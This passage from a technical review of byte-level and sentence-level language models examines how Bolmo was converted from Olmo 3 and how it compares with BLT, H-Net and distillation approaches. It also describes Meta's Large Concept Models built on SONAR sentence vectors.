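The two targets differ because the core's layers can amplify a small error in a vector and shrink a large one. Suppose the early layers multiply the first number of every vector by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the token's vector is (1, 1). An encoder output of (1.1, 1) is off by 0.1, which the layers increase to 1. An output of (1, 1.5) is off by 0.5, which they reduce to 0.05. A loss on the lookup table would mainly reduce the second error, even though it hardly matters. A loss after four layers would mainly reduce the first, and it also reflects how attention spreads an error from one patch to the next.

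Minixhofer and colleagues say that four layers worked substantially better than none and added little computation, since training has to compute gradients through only a small part of the core. The encoder still ended up very close to the old table. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the cosine similarity between its patch vectors and the token vectors was 99.8%.

The decoder has to replace Olmo 3's output table, and its training compares its probabilities with Olmo 3's. Suppose Olmo 3 gives the token " cat" a probability of 0.01. If a decoder predicts only bytes, multiplying its probabilities for the space, "c", "a" and "t" gives the probability that the text continues with those four bytes. That can't be compared with 0.01, because it also includes continuations such as " cats" and " catch". Bolmo's decoder therefore predicts, together with each byte, whether a patch ends there, which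 doubles its output table from 256 entries to 512. When only the "t" is marked as the end of a patch, the product is the probability of the token " cat" alone and should equal 0.01.

### Why "flowerbed" needs a byte of lookahead

Imitating Olmo 3 in this way requires the same boundaries as its tokenizer, and a predictor that works strictly from left to right cannot reproduce them. Minixhofer and colleagues give the example of "flowerbed", where the most sensible cut is after "flower". At the "r", the predictor has the same information whether the text continues as "flowerbed" or "flowers", so it must cut there in both cases or in neither. It could wait until the "b" shows that a new part has begun, but then the first patch is "flowerb". The H-Net conversion by Hwang and colleagues cut text this way because it marked the start of the next token instead of the end of the last one.

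Bolmo's predictor uses H-Net's cosine score but compares the state at each byte with the state at the following byte. At the "r" of "flower", for example, its decision can depend on whether the next byte is the "b" of "flowerbed" or the "s" of "flowers". A tokenizer can use any amount of later text, so one extra byte is not always enough, but the predictor's decisions soon matched the tokenizer's at more than 99% of bytes.

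The next byte is available only when the model reads existing text. During generation, the decoder's end marks set the boundaries instead. A token model works in the same way, since its tokenizer divides the prompt with the whole text available, and the model then sets the boundaries of its own text by choosing tokens. The lookahead also gives Bolmo no unfair advantage in training, because the decoder must predict each end mark before it receives the next byte, and a wrong prediction adds to its loss.

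Minixhofer and colleagues compared the options in the smaller model after the first stage. The scores are averages over nine tests, on which the original OLMo 2 scored 59.3:

| What the predictor marks | Agreement with tokenizer | Score with the tokenizer's own boundaries | Score with predicted boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the next token, no lookahead | 99.2% | 55.7 | 53.4 |
| End of the token, no lookahead | 96.0% | 58.0 | 42.5 |
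| End of the token, one byte of lookahead | 99.2% | 57.9 | 55.6 |

The second row, the most interesting for tokenizer dependence, shows that errors at 4% of bytes lowered the score by 15.5 points. Tokens average about 4.4 bytes, so this is roughly one error for every six tokens. That is far less disruption than splitting a whole prompt into single characters, which Qwen tolerated well. At first sight, the frozen core looks extremely sensitive to changes in the tokens it was trained on.

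The problem may lie more in the encoder than in the core. The encoder was trained only with the tokenizer's true boundaries, so it was never trained to produce a useful patch vector at any other byte. When the predictor misplaced a boundary, the core received a vector unlike any it had been trained on, whereas a token model given an oddly split prompt still receives familiar token vectors. Training an encoder with some deliberately misplaced boundaries would help separate the two explanations.

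### Training all the weights

In the second stage, the whole model trains on 39.3 billion tokens (about 173 billion bytes) to predict the next byte. This stage drops the losses that tied the encoder and decoder to Olmo 3, but the boundary predictor still learns from the tokenizer.

Further training can damage a finished model, particularly if the new text is narrower than the old. Minixhofer and colleagues therefore also trained the original Olmo 3 on the same text for the same 39.3 billion tokens, without converting it. The table shows average scores by category, with BLT's released model of 7 billion parameters for comparison:

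| Category | Bolmo | Olmo 3, continued training | Olmo 3 | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and characters | 75.1 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 49.3 |
| Programming | 40.7 | 37.8 | 39.5 | 31.6 |
| Mathematics | 48.9 | 49.8 | 55.3 | 15.7 |
| Multiple choice, science and medicine | 65.5 | 66.1 | 66.3 | 49.0 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 75.8 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 56.6 |
| Open questions and text completion | 70.9 | 71.7 | 72.4 | 68.4 |

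Bolmo scored lower than Olmo 3 in four of the six categories, but so did the control, by nearly as much. In mathematics, Bolmo scored 6.4 points below Olmo 3 and the control scored 5.5 points below. Bolmo was less than one point behind the control in all four categories, so the change from tokens to bytes itself lowered scores very little.

Which model does better at programming depends on how many attempts each gets. On HumanEval, Bolmo solved 40.6% of problems at the first attempt and Olmo 3 solved 49.0%. With 16 attempts, Bolmo solved 74.7% and Olmo 3 solved 71.1%. Bolmo seems to produce more varied programs, but Minixhofer and colleagues tried only one sampling setting and don't claim that this is a general property of byte-level models.

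The large gap between Bolmo and BLT is weak evidence about the two designs, because Bolmo inherited the results of Olmo 3's training, while BLT's developers trained theirs from scratch on different data. The smaller Bolmo, which was built from the older and weaker OLMo 2, averaged 58.2 on 22 tests, compared with 58.3 for OLMo 2 and 58.5 for the smaller BLT. Counting its tables of hashed byte strings, the smaller BLT has 4.5 billion parameters, about three times as many as the other two models.

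On CUTE, Edman and Fraser report 78.6 for Bolmo and 72.9 for its token-based counterpart. In the original results, 72.9 is the control's score, and the Olmo 3 from which Bolmo was made scored only 56.9. The choice of token model for comparison matters because the training text for both Bolmo and the control included spelling exercises in the style of CUTE, but none of its test words. The exercises raised a token model's score by 16 points, and the change to bytes added another 5.7.

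Minixhofer and colleagues added the exercises because they found that byte-level models, despite their access to letters, did not otherwise acquire the skill in such a short training run. Edman and Fraser attribute Bolmo's imperfect score to its word-level core and to the small share of exercises in the text, only 0.04%. Although the exercises were all in English, what the models learned carried over to other languages. On EXECUTE, a multilingual version of CUTE, Bolmo scored 71.6, the control 69.2 and the original Olmo 3 55.1.

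### How much of the tokenizer remains

Good performance from Bolmo's basic version is weak evidence that its token-trained core works on meanings and doesn't need tokens, because most of what the tokenizer supplied is still present in the byte model in another form.

The patches are the tokenizer's tokens, apart from the occasional error. The vectors are also nearly the same, and the encoder has an easy way to produce them. At each byte, it receives the sum of a vector for that byte and a vector from the old token model:

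$$e_i=E_{\text{byte}}(x_i)+E_{\text{token}}(\text{longest token ending at } i)$$

At the "s" of " cats", the longest vocabulary item that ends there is normally " cats" itself. The second term is then the vector the encoder is supposed to produce, so the encoder has little left to learn from the letters. Minixhofer and colleagues say that these vectors are not strictly necessary and that a larger encoder can generally do equally well without them. Even then, the encoder would only be computing the old lookup table's entries from their spelling. This is consistent with the token-space view, because the core would still receive vocabulary items in the order it was trained on.

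The output side has changed more. Bolmo discards the old unembedding matrix, and nothing in the second stage requires the core's last state to lie near a vocabulary vector. But the core had learned to produce states near those vectors over trillions of tokens, and the second stage was short, with a learning rate for the core about half that of the new parts. The core may have kept its old organisation because nothing in training pushed it to change.

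Leaving out the first stage did surprisingly little harm. Minixhofer and colleagues trained some versions without it, starting the new parts from random weights and using no loss that compared them with the token model's states or probabilities. They lengthened this training by 17% to make up for the missing stage. These models had a slightly higher loss in bits per byte, but the gap shrank during training, and the larger model was affected less. So a core can be attached to byte-level parts through next-byte prediction alone, at least when the boundaries still come from the tokenizer. To tell whether the new parts adapted to the core or the core adapted to them, we would need to know how far the core's weights moved in these runs.

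### Patches longer than tokens

The versions whose patches no longer match the vocabulary are more informative. To make them, Minixhofer and colleagues removed some of the boundaries set by OLMo 2's tokenizer, merging neighbouring tokens until the patches reached a chosen average length. A merged patch might cover "flowerbed" or several words, and the old lookup table has no entry for most such strings. The encoder must combine information from several tokens in one vector, and the core runs fewer times on the same text.

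The Bolmo paper tests three ways to choose the merges. One repeatedly joined the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens within each training example. The other two used a separate token model with 370 million parameters to join the pairs that were easiest to predict, one measuring this by the model's uncertainty and the other by its actual loss. Bolmo needed this extra model only during training, because its own predictor learned to place the boundaries. The patches did not quite reach the intended lengths because the predictor shares the encoder with next-byte prediction, and training balanced the two tasks.

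Performance declined smoothly as the patches grew longer, even once they no longer matched items in the vocabulary. This suggests that the core isn't limited to the items it was trained with. Minixhofer and colleagues also gave the original token model new vocabularies of 200,000 and 400,000 items, including tokens that span several words. That model also kept most of its performance, so token models can adapt to longer units too. But somewhere between the two sizes, scoring every vocabulary item at every step began to take up most of the computation. A byte-level decoder doesn't have this limit, and the 7-billion-parameter Bolmo becomes faster than Olmo 3 when its patches average about 6.6 bytes, or one and a half tokens. With patches of token length, it is somewhat slower, at about 125 bytes per second compared with 150 for Olmo 3.

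There are two reasons for caution. First, the core's weights changed during this training, so the results show that it could learn to use longer patches but leave open whether it could have used them from the start. Second, the new patches still started and ended at boundaries between tokens.

The comparison between merging rules is weak evidence of some dependence on the old units. Merging frequent pairs worked better than merging predictable ones, contrary to what earlier studies of entropy-based patches suggest. Minixhofer and colleagues think this may be particular to converted models, because merging frequent pairs produces the fewest different combinations and so departs least from what the core had already learned. They have not tested this explanation by training models from scratch.

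### Adding the token model's later training

After next-token prediction, developers usually give a model post-training, which adjusts the weights further so that it follows instructions better. The Olmo 3 family includes a version that has learned to follow instructions through reinforcement learning, in which training rewards good answers. Minixhofer and colleagues transferred this ability to Bolmo without any training, by a method called task arithmetic. For every weight in the core, they calculated

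$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{Bolmo}}+\bigl(\theta_{\text{post-trained}}-\theta_{\text{Olmo 3}}\bigr)$$

If post-training raised a weight in Olmo 3 from 0.50 to 0.53 and the same weight in Bolmo is 0.48, adding the 0.03 increase gives Bolmo a new value of 0.51. Bolmo's encoder and decoder do not change, because Olmo 3 has no corresponding weights.

On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, the scores were:

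| Model | Before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 35.4% | 66.9% |
| Bolmo | 31.1% | 67.4% |

Bolmo gained slightly more from the changes borrowed from Olmo 3's post-training than Olmo 3 had gained from that training itself. This is a stricter test of whether Bolmo's core was preserved than good benchmark scores are, because the changes were learned for a model that reads and writes tokens. If the second stage had substantially reorganised the core, adding them should have helped little and perhaps done harm. Evidently the core still uses much the same directions in its hidden states for the same purposes, and what the post-training taught does not depend on the tokenizer or the output table.

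This does not show that the core's computation was originally free of tokens, because the changes would work equally well on a core that was organised around vocabulary items and barely altered by the conversion. The method also would not work on a byte model trained from scratch, because separately trained models do not share coordinates.

The transfer also depends on how the post-training was done. Bolmo's encoder and decoder are fitted to the base model, so the method should work only if the post-trained core is still compatible with the base model's input and output tables. Minixhofer and colleagues tested this on a range of ordinary token models by putting the base model's tables into the post-trained version and measuring its loss on instruction data. The swap hardly affected many models, including the Olmo 3 versions trained by reinforcement learning, but made others substantially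 worse. Larger models tended to be less affected, but the trend was weak.

In the models that failed, post-training had changed the tables and the core together, so neither worked properly with the old version of the other. The same failure could occur with any input format, since layers that train together can always come to depend on each other's coordinates. This includes a core that received only abstract meanings, though it might be expected to tolerate a mismatch better.

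### BLT, H-Net and a sequential recipe

Earlier conversions had lost more. Pagnoni and colleagues started a BLT from the weights of Llama 3.1 and then trained it in the usual way, with no stage devoted to imitating the original. Hwang and colleagues added two losses to their H-Net conversion, one for the tokenizer's boundaries and one for the token vectors. Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, compared both with a method of their own, which they applied to Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. The table includes their Llama and Qwen conversions. Its last column gives the average drop across the tests available in each case:

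| Conversion | Original model | Bytes of training | MMLU before and after | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLT | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 220 billion | 66.3 → 63.7 | 7.34 |
| H-Net | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 189 billion | 56.1 → 51.9 | 2.99 |
| Bao and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 125 billion | 56.0 → 51.8 | 2.91 |
| Bao and colleagues | Qwen 3, 4 billion | 125 billion | 73.0 → 68.5 | 2.19 |

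BLT is the only one of these whose patches do not copy the tokenizer, and it has the largest average drop, as we would expect if a token-trained core depended on its old units. But a 16.8-point fall on ARC-Easy accounts for nearly half of the total drop. BLT also had no help matching the original model's states, so the patch boundaries are only one possible cause. On MMLU, it lost 2.6 points after retraining, less than any of the others. That is arguably quite a good result for a core that suddenly received patches cut by entropy, and better evidence of flexibility than Bolmo's near-perfect imitation.

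Bao and colleagues regard mismatched boundaries as the central difficulty in such conversions, so they leave boundary prediction until the end of the first of two training stages. The encoder first learns to match the token vectors at the ends of tokens. The encoder and core then train together to reproduce the original model's probabilities, still with the tokenizer's boundaries and the old output table. Finally, the boundary predictor learns to place the same boundaries by itself, with one byte of lookahead as in Bolmo, while everything else stays frozen. The model now takes bytes as input but still outputs tokens. The second stage replaces the output table with a byte-level decoder, trains the decoder alone and then trains the whole model.

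The intermediate model makes it possible to separate the effects of changing the input and the output. With byte input and token output, the Llama version lost an average of 1.26 points and the Qwen version 1.71. Changing the output as well raised these losses to 2.91 and 2.19. More than half of Llama's loss therefore came with the output change, although the additional training may also have contributed, as it did for Olmo 3.

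It is less clear that the sequential method is better than Bolmo's, which trains the encoder, decoder and boundary predictor at the same time. Bao and colleagues argue that the losses then compete and make training unstable. But Minixhofer and colleagues developed Bolmo's procedure on OLMo 2 and applied it to Olmo 3 without adjustment. In the first version of their paper, Bao and colleagues compared the two methods on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Over seven tests, the original model averaged 61.9, Bolmo averaged 60.3, and their own byte-level model, trained on a little over half as much text as Bolmo, averaged 58.1.

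That version also reports training without the first step, which aligns the encoder with the token vectors. After 20 billion bytes, the score on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, was 31.2 instead of 70.7. Bolmo's runs without a first stage showed no such drop. They used about ten times as much text, which may fully explain the difference, but Bolmo's encoder also normally receives the old token vectors as part of its input. A token-trained core can apparently adjust to unfamiliar input vectors, but slowly.

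Copying the tokenizer also made the converted models worse at handling damaged text than the token models they came from, although BLT models trained from scratch had handled it much better than token models. On versions of HellaSwag with altered letters, Bao and colleagues found that the average fell from 54.1 for the original Llama to 51.4 for its byte-level version, and from 58.2 to 48.9 for Qwen. They also found that the boundary predictor had learned to cut just before every space. On text with a space after every letter, it therefore cut after every letter, and the core received the same kind of fragments that a tokenizer would have given it. Byte input therefore does not protect a model from misspellings if they disrupt its patches as easily as they disrupt tokens.

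### Passing on predictions without the weights

All these conversions reuse the token model's core, so they cannot show whether a byte-level model would develop a similar core on its own. Distillation can also work without shared weights. A smaller model, the student, starts from random weights and learns to match the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, gives to each possible continuation. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the teacher and trained flat byte models and token models as students, each with 1.28 billion parameters in its layers.

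The teacher assigns probabilities to tokens, which first have to be converted into probabilities for bytes. In one example, the teacher gives the next token "isu" a probability of 0.5, "isk" 0.125 and "is" 0.125. To predict what follows the letters "is", a simple method drops the token "is", because it has no third letter, and gives "u" a probability of 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. This leaves out the case where the token "is" is followed by another token, which could begin with any letter. The exact method adds a symbol for the end of a token, much as Bolmo does, so the student learns 0.667 for "u", 0.167 for "k" and 0.167 for the end symbol.

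With little training, the token students had the lowest loss, but they soon stopped improving and the byte students overtook them. Curves fitted to the results level off at 0.941 bits per byte for the token student, 0.902 for the plain byte student and 0.898 for the one with end symbols. These limits are extrapolations, but they suggest that a flat byte model can learn from a token model's predictions at least as well as another token model can. The plain byte student did better than the token student without the tokenizer's boundaries, and bringing them back into the text with end symbols helped a little more.

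The byte students' advantage most likely comes from their greater computation. The plain byte student used nearly five times as much computation as the token student on the same text, and the version with end symbols used more than six times as much. Marathe and colleagues note that the fitted limits fall as the computation per token rises. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they passed a token model's text through the same layers four times.

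The fitted curves also cast doubt on how much the byte students gain from the teacher. Token models had a lower, and so better, limit with distillation (0.941) than with ordinary training on the same text (0.957). For plain byte models, the limit was 0.902 with distillation and 0.897 without it. The teacher helped the byte models over the range that Marathe and colleagues measured, but if the curves are right, a byte model with enough training would do slightly better by learning from the text alone.

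## Large Concept Models: predicting the next sentence vector

Most byte-level models with patches give their core about one vector per word, but the core of a Large Concept Model (LCM) receives one vector per sentence and predicts the vector of the next sentence. Meta released the first LCMs in December 2024 and calls each sentence vector a concept. Because the core never handles letters, words or tokens, the design seems to be a very direct test of whether a language model can work on meanings alone, although how much we can conclude from it depends on where the sentence vectors come from.

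### SONAR: one vector for each sentence

The vectors come from SONAR, a pair of networks that Meta released in 2023. The encoder turns a sentence in any of 200 languages into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the decoder turns the vector back into text in any of those languages. A sentence and its translations should have nearly the same vector.

Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, started from NLLB, a token-based translation model with about 1 billion parameters, 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers. NLLB's decoder has access to a hidden state for every token of the input. Duquenne and his co-authors replaced these states with their average, so that the decoder has to write the whole sentence from a single vector. They then trained the two networks with three losses:

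$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distance}}+0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoising}}$$

The translation loss trains the decoder to produce the correct translation. The distance loss is the squared difference between the vectors of a sentence and its translation. Giving every sentence the same vector would bring this loss to zero, but the decoder could not then tell sentences apart, and the translation loss would be very high. The denoising loss trains the decoder to restore a sentence from the vector of a damaged copy, which makes the vectors preserve more of the wording.

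The table shows how the choice of losses affected the result, averaged over the 200 languages. The first two columns of scores use BLEU, the measure of word overlap. A matching error occurs when the English vector closest to a sentence's own does not belong to its translation. The last column adds decoys to the search, such as copies of the translation with a changed name or number:

| Training losses | Round trip in the same language | Translation into English | Matching errors | Matching errors with decoys |
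|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 28.6 | 33.2 | 1.3% | 19.6% |
| Translation and exact copying | 94.6 | 17.6 | 15.9% | 65.7% |
| Translation and distance | 27.2 | 31.7 | 1.3% | 14.3% |
| SONAR | 32.4 | 32.9 | 1.4% | 15.2% |
| SONAR, decoder trained further | 41.7 | 32.7 | 1.4% | 15.2% |

Training on exact copying let the network reconstruct sentences almost perfectly, so a single vector can hold nearly all the wording of a sentence. But it also moved the vectors of translations further apart, and Duquenne and colleagues concluded that the network had learned separate representations for separate languages. Learning to compress sentences therefore does not always produce a space shared between languages. SONAR has one because its developers chose losses that favour it, although this meant that its vectors preserved less of the wording.

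SONAR often decodes a sentence's vector into a paraphrase of the original. In one example, a long sentence about a diabetes researcher kept all its names, but "cautioned" became "warned" and "early days" became "early stages". SONAR reconstructs English much more accurately than the average language, with a round-trip BLEU of about 80, but Duquenne et al. point out that the decoder is a kind of language model and may fill in details that the vector does not contain.

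SONAR also includes speech encoders, trained to turn a recording into the vector that SONAR gives its transcript. The text decoder could then translate speech into English without any training on speech vectors. Its average BLEU was 25.3, compared with 24.5 for Whisper, a speech model trained directly on translation. This is good evidence that SONAR gives similar vectors to speech and text with the same meaning, because the decoder would otherwise have produced nonsense.

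*Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) describes a considerably stronger successor to SONAR that covers 4,200 language varieties in text and 177 languages in speech, along with computer code and mathematics. OmniSONAR starts from a large language model trained mostly on English instead of a translation model. Its developers first taught that model to translate, then added a contrastive loss, which moves a sentence's vector toward that of its translation and away from those of other sentences, including artificial near-copies with a different meaning. They report half as many matching errors as the best earlier models on the original 200 languages, and better translation than a 3-billion-parameter version of NLLB on several benchmarks. The LCMs predate this work and use the original SONAR.

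### From text to concepts and back

In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) left SONAR's encoder and decoder unchanged and trained only the core between them. A separate program splits a document into sentences, and the encoder turns each one into a vector. The core, a Transformer, takes these vectors in order and predicts the next one, which the decoder converts to text. If a document begins "The cats slept. The dog barked.", the core receives two vectors and predicts a third.

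Splitting text into sentences isn't simple, because web text often lacks punctuation and SONAR handles long sentences badly. Barrault and colleagues compared splitting programs by encoding and decoding about 500,000 sentences with SONAR. The reconstructions were clearly worse for sentences of more than 250 characters, so they capped the length at 200 and let the program cut longer sentences at the next most likely boundary, which turns each one into several concepts.

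Every training document ends with the added sentence "End of text." so that the model learns when to stop. Generation ends when the predicted vector has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with either the vector of that sentence or the previous predicted vector.

### Why squared error predicts an average

The simplest LCM learns to minimise the squared distance between its prediction $\hat x_n$ and the vector $x_n$ of the sentence that actually came next:

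$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert \hat x_n-x_n\rVert^2$$

Training to minimise squared error is a problem whenever a text could continue in several ways. Suppose the sentence after "Anna opened the letter" is equally likely to be "She laughed", with the vector (1, 0), or "She cried", with the vector (0, 1). If the model predicts (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 1. If it predicts the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), its error is always 0.5. Training therefore favours the midpoint, although that vector represents neither sentence and perhaps no sentence at all.

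The same holds for any number of continuations. If *m* is their average, weighted by probability, the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat x-x\rVert^2=\lVert \hat x-m\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert x-m\rVert^2$$

The model controls only the first term, which is smallest when it predicts *m*. A token model avoids the problem because it can give "laughed" and "cried" a probability of 50% each.

### Diffusion and quantised versions

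Diffusion, a method best known from image generators, lets the core choose one continuation. During training, the true next vector $x^0$ is mixed with random noise ε:

$$x^t=\alpha_t x^0+\sigma_t\,\epsilon,\qquad \alpha_t^2+\sigma_t^2=1$$

The core learns to predict the clean vector from the noisy one and the preceding sentences. To generate a sentence, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in 40 steps.

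Each step still uses squared error, and when the input is pure noise, the best prediction is still the midpoint. But one outcome soon becomes more likely given the noisy vector. Suppose the vector is (0.9, 0.1) when α is 0.8 and σ is 0.6. It is about six times as likely to have come from "She laughed." as from "She cried.", so the best prediction is (0.86, 0.14). Later steps move the prediction closer to (1, 0), though a different random start could have led to (0, 1).

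Barrault and colleagues built two diffusion models. One uses a single network to process the preceding sentences and remove the noise. The other uses a separate network for each task.

The quantised versions replace each vector with a sum of entries from 64 lists, each with 8,192 entries. For the vector (0.93, 0.18), the nearest entry in the first list might be (1, 0), which leaves a remainder of (−0.07, 0.18). The entry nearest to that remainder in the second list might be (0, 0.2), which leaves (−0.07, −0.02), and so on. One version assigns a probability to every entry in a list, much as a token model does with its vocabulary. The other predicts a continuous vector and uses it to select an entry. With all 64 lists, the round-trip BLEU was only about 70% of its value for the original vectors.

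The table compares models with about 1.6 billion trainable parameters. The distances are for web text. "Help from context" measures how much easier the predicted sentence is for GPT-2, a small token model, to predict when it also receives the ten preceding sentences. The last two columns are for stories written after instruction tuning, with ROUGE-L measuring word overlap with a reference story:

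| Model | Distance to true vector | Distance after decoding and re-encoding | Help from context | Coherence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.204 | 0.261 | −0.105 | 0.482 | 23.7 |
| Diffusion, one network | 0.279 | 0.273 | 1.110 | 0.968 | 33.4 |
| Diffusion, two networks | 0.265 | 0.261 | 1.134 | 0.938 | 33.6 |
| Quantised, continuous prediction | 0.279 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0.847 | 30.9 |
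| Quantised, probabilities | 0.270 | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.704 | 28.0 |
| Token model | – | – | – | 0.984 | 34.9 |

The squared-error model's predictions were the closest to the true vectors, as its training would suggest, but it lost this lead once SONAR had decoded the predictions into text and encoded that text again. We would expect this if many of the predictions lay between the vectors of real sentences, and the model's incoherent stories are consistent with that explanation.

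The diffusion models' scores for help from context are probably too high, because these models paraphrased earlier text a great deal, and a sentence that repeats earlier text is easy to predict from it. On web text, the highest similarity between a predicted vector and any earlier sentence was more than twice as high as for the true next sentence. Guidance, a setting that strengthens the influence of the preceding text, increased both the paraphrasing and the help from context. However, the coherence and ROUGE-L scores rank the three kinds of LCM in the same order as help from context does, so that measure is not the only evidence of diffusion's advantage.

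The quantised model that predicts probabilities is the version most like a token model, but it performed worse than the other quantised model. Barrault and colleagues suspect that the codebook entries are hard to predict because SONAR was not trained to produce vectors that are easy to quantise. The entries came from a clustering algorithm, so they need not represent recognisable pieces of meaning.

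The 1.4-billion-parameter token model, trained on the same text as the LCMs, was slightly better than the best of them. The real gap may be larger, because the LCMs also relied on SONAR's frozen networks, which had been trained on a large amount of translated text.

### Summaries by the larger model

Barrault and colleagues then trained a diffusion model of the two-network type with 7 billion parameters, on 2.7 trillion tokens of text, or 142 billion sentences. After instruction tuning, they tested it mainly on summarising news articles and on the reverse task of expanding a summary into an article. Fluency and coverage in the table are scores from trained classifiers, which estimate whether the sentences are grammatical and whether a summary captures the main ideas:

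| Task and measure | LCM | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN DailyMail summaries, ROUGE-L | 36.5 | 35.0 | 36.1 | – |
| Fluency | 0.767 | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.850 |
| Coverage | 0.459 | 0.692 | 0.676 | 0.586 |
| XSum summaries, ROUGE-L | 23.7 | 20.4 | 21.2 | – |
| Fluency | 0.683 | 0.941 | 0.922 | 0.987 |
| Coverage | 0.284 | 0.658 | 0.621 | 0.418 |
| Expanding CNN DailyMail summaries, ROUGE-L | 30.9 | 37.8 | 34.2 | – |
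| Fluency | 0.474 | 0.844 | 0.959 | – |

The LCM's summaries overlapped most with the human ones, but they were less fluent and left out more of the main ideas. Barrault's team suggests that the classifiers favour text written by language models, since human summaries also tend to score lower. That may explain some of the gap in coverage, but it does not explain the fluency scores on XSum, where human summaries scored higher than every model and the LCM scored far below the human ones. The LCM also had lower coverage than the human summaries on both sets of articles.

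When summarizing documents of about 5,000 words to a tenth of their length, the LCM scored 29.4 on ROUGE-L, about the same as Gemma, another token model of similar size (29.3), and well below Llama (42.9). The LCM scored higher than Llama, 0.623 to 0.486, on a measure of whether the source supports the summary's claims.

These tasks suit a model that works on sentences, because a summary can keep the gist and change the words. The paper has no results for the 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions, programming or mathematics, the tests reported for most byte-level models. Barrault and colleagues expect the model to have difficulty with such tests because, unlike next-token prediction, diffusion does not directly train it to favor the right answer over close alternatives.

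By a theoretical estimate, the LCM needs less computation on long texts than a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, unless the sentences are shorter than about ten tokens. Its core processes far fewer units, which saves more computation than the 40 steps for each new sentence add.

### Fragile vectors and rare sentences

Some of the LCM's poor fluency may come from SONAR. Small changes to a sentence vector can change the decoded text drastically, and a model that predicts vectors will always make small errors. Barrault and colleagues measured this fragility by adding noise to the vectors of 50 million pieces of text and comparing the decoded text with the original. Long sentences were more fragile than short ones. The most fragile 5% consisted largely of links, references, identification codes, numbers and text in mixed languages, which were probably rare in SONAR's training data.

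A decoder trained on noisy vectors tolerated the errors much better and raised the round-trip BLEU for ordinary English web text from 75.7 to 87.5. So part of the fragility comes from the decoder rather than the vectors.

The sentence may also be too large a unit to learn from. Most tokens in a model's vocabulary recur many times in training, but nearly every sentence in a large collection of text occurs only once. The LCM therefore has to generalise from similar vectors, and SONAR's training ensures only that sentences with almost the same meaning have similar vectors. It guarantees nothing about loosely related sentences, such as a question and its answer, although these relations matter most for predicting the next sentence.

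Predicting a unit larger than the sentence helped a little. In one experiment, a smaller LCM also learned to predict a vector for the topic of the coming paragraph. Its coherence, as rated by Llama 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 5, rose from 2.74 to 2.82. Llama 3.1, which is a token model, also generated the topic descriptions used in training.

### Trained on English, tested in 42 languages

The strongest evidence that the core works on meanings comes from languages it was never trained on. The core learned only from English, but SONAR can encode an article in Burmese and decode the predicted vectors into Burmese. If the Burmese vectors are close to the vectors for the same sentences in English, the same core can summarise the article without modification.

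Barrault and colleagues tested this on news summaries in 42 languages. The LCM's ROUGE-L was above 20 in several languages with little text online, including Pashto, Burmese, Hausa and Welsh. Scores in different languages are not directly comparable, because ROUGE-L depends on how a program divides each language into words. It is fairer to compare the LCM with Llama 3.1 within a single language. In English, the LCM scored 23.5 and Llama scored 20.7. Over the six languages in the test that both models officially support, the LCM averaged 20.2 and Llama averaged 19.7.

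The LCM and Llama both average about 19.5 over French, Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The paper states in its conclusion that the LCM also beats Llama on average in the foreign languages that Llama supports, but that average includes English as well as these five, and the LCM's lead in English accounts for the whole difference. The tie is still impressive because the LCM's core was trained only on English, while Llama was trained on all five.

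SONAR accounts for most of the transfer, because its encoder and decoder had already learned all these languages from translations. The result also shows that a core can learn to summarise from English vectors and apply the skill to vectors from other languages. A core that relied on English wording, or on traces of English in the vectors, would have done much worse.

OmniSONAR gives a similar result on harder tasks. Janeiro and colleagues trained a language model called Spectrum to work with OmniSONAR's vectors, again using only English text. On XBelebele, a multilingual reading comprehension test, Spectrum scored 61%, which they describe as a 16% improvement over a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its comprehension also carried over to speech.

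### Traces of language inside SONAR

An analysis from November 2024 suggests that Barrault and colleagues go too far in stating that the core has no information about the language or form of its input. In *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the hidden states of SONAR and two other models for the same sentences in 30 languages, as text and as speech. They used SVCCA, a similarity score that, like CKA, does not require two sets of states to share a coordinate system.

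In a middle layer of SONAR's text encoder, sentences were already grouped by meaning, while speech at a similar depth was still grouped by language or language family. SONAR's design alone could explain the speech grouping, because it uses separate speech encoders for different languages or families, and training requires only their final vectors to match the text vectors.

The final vectors are more relevant to the LCM because its core receives only those. For most languages, a written sentence was more similar to a recording of the same sentence than to its translations. Lee, Liu and colleagues infer that SONAR aligns speech with text more closely than it aligns languages with each other. Some of the difference may reflect meaning, because a recording has the same words as its transcript, while a translation rarely says exactly the same thing. Languages with less training data were less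 well aligned.

SVCCA can miss the type of difference that matters most here. If every Hindi vector were shifted from its English counterpart by the same offset, the score would not change, but a core trained on English would receive unfamiliar input. A linear probe trained to identify the language from SONAR's final vectors would be a more direct test. The LCM's results in other languages suggest that any such shift is small enough for the core to work despite it.

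### A space of meanings built from tokens

The LCM shows that a core can predict coherent text without receiving or producing anything that corresponds to a vocabulary item. BLT shows the same for patches of about word size and gets much better results. The LCM works with whole sentences and also transfers between languages, which is hard to explain on a strict token-space view.

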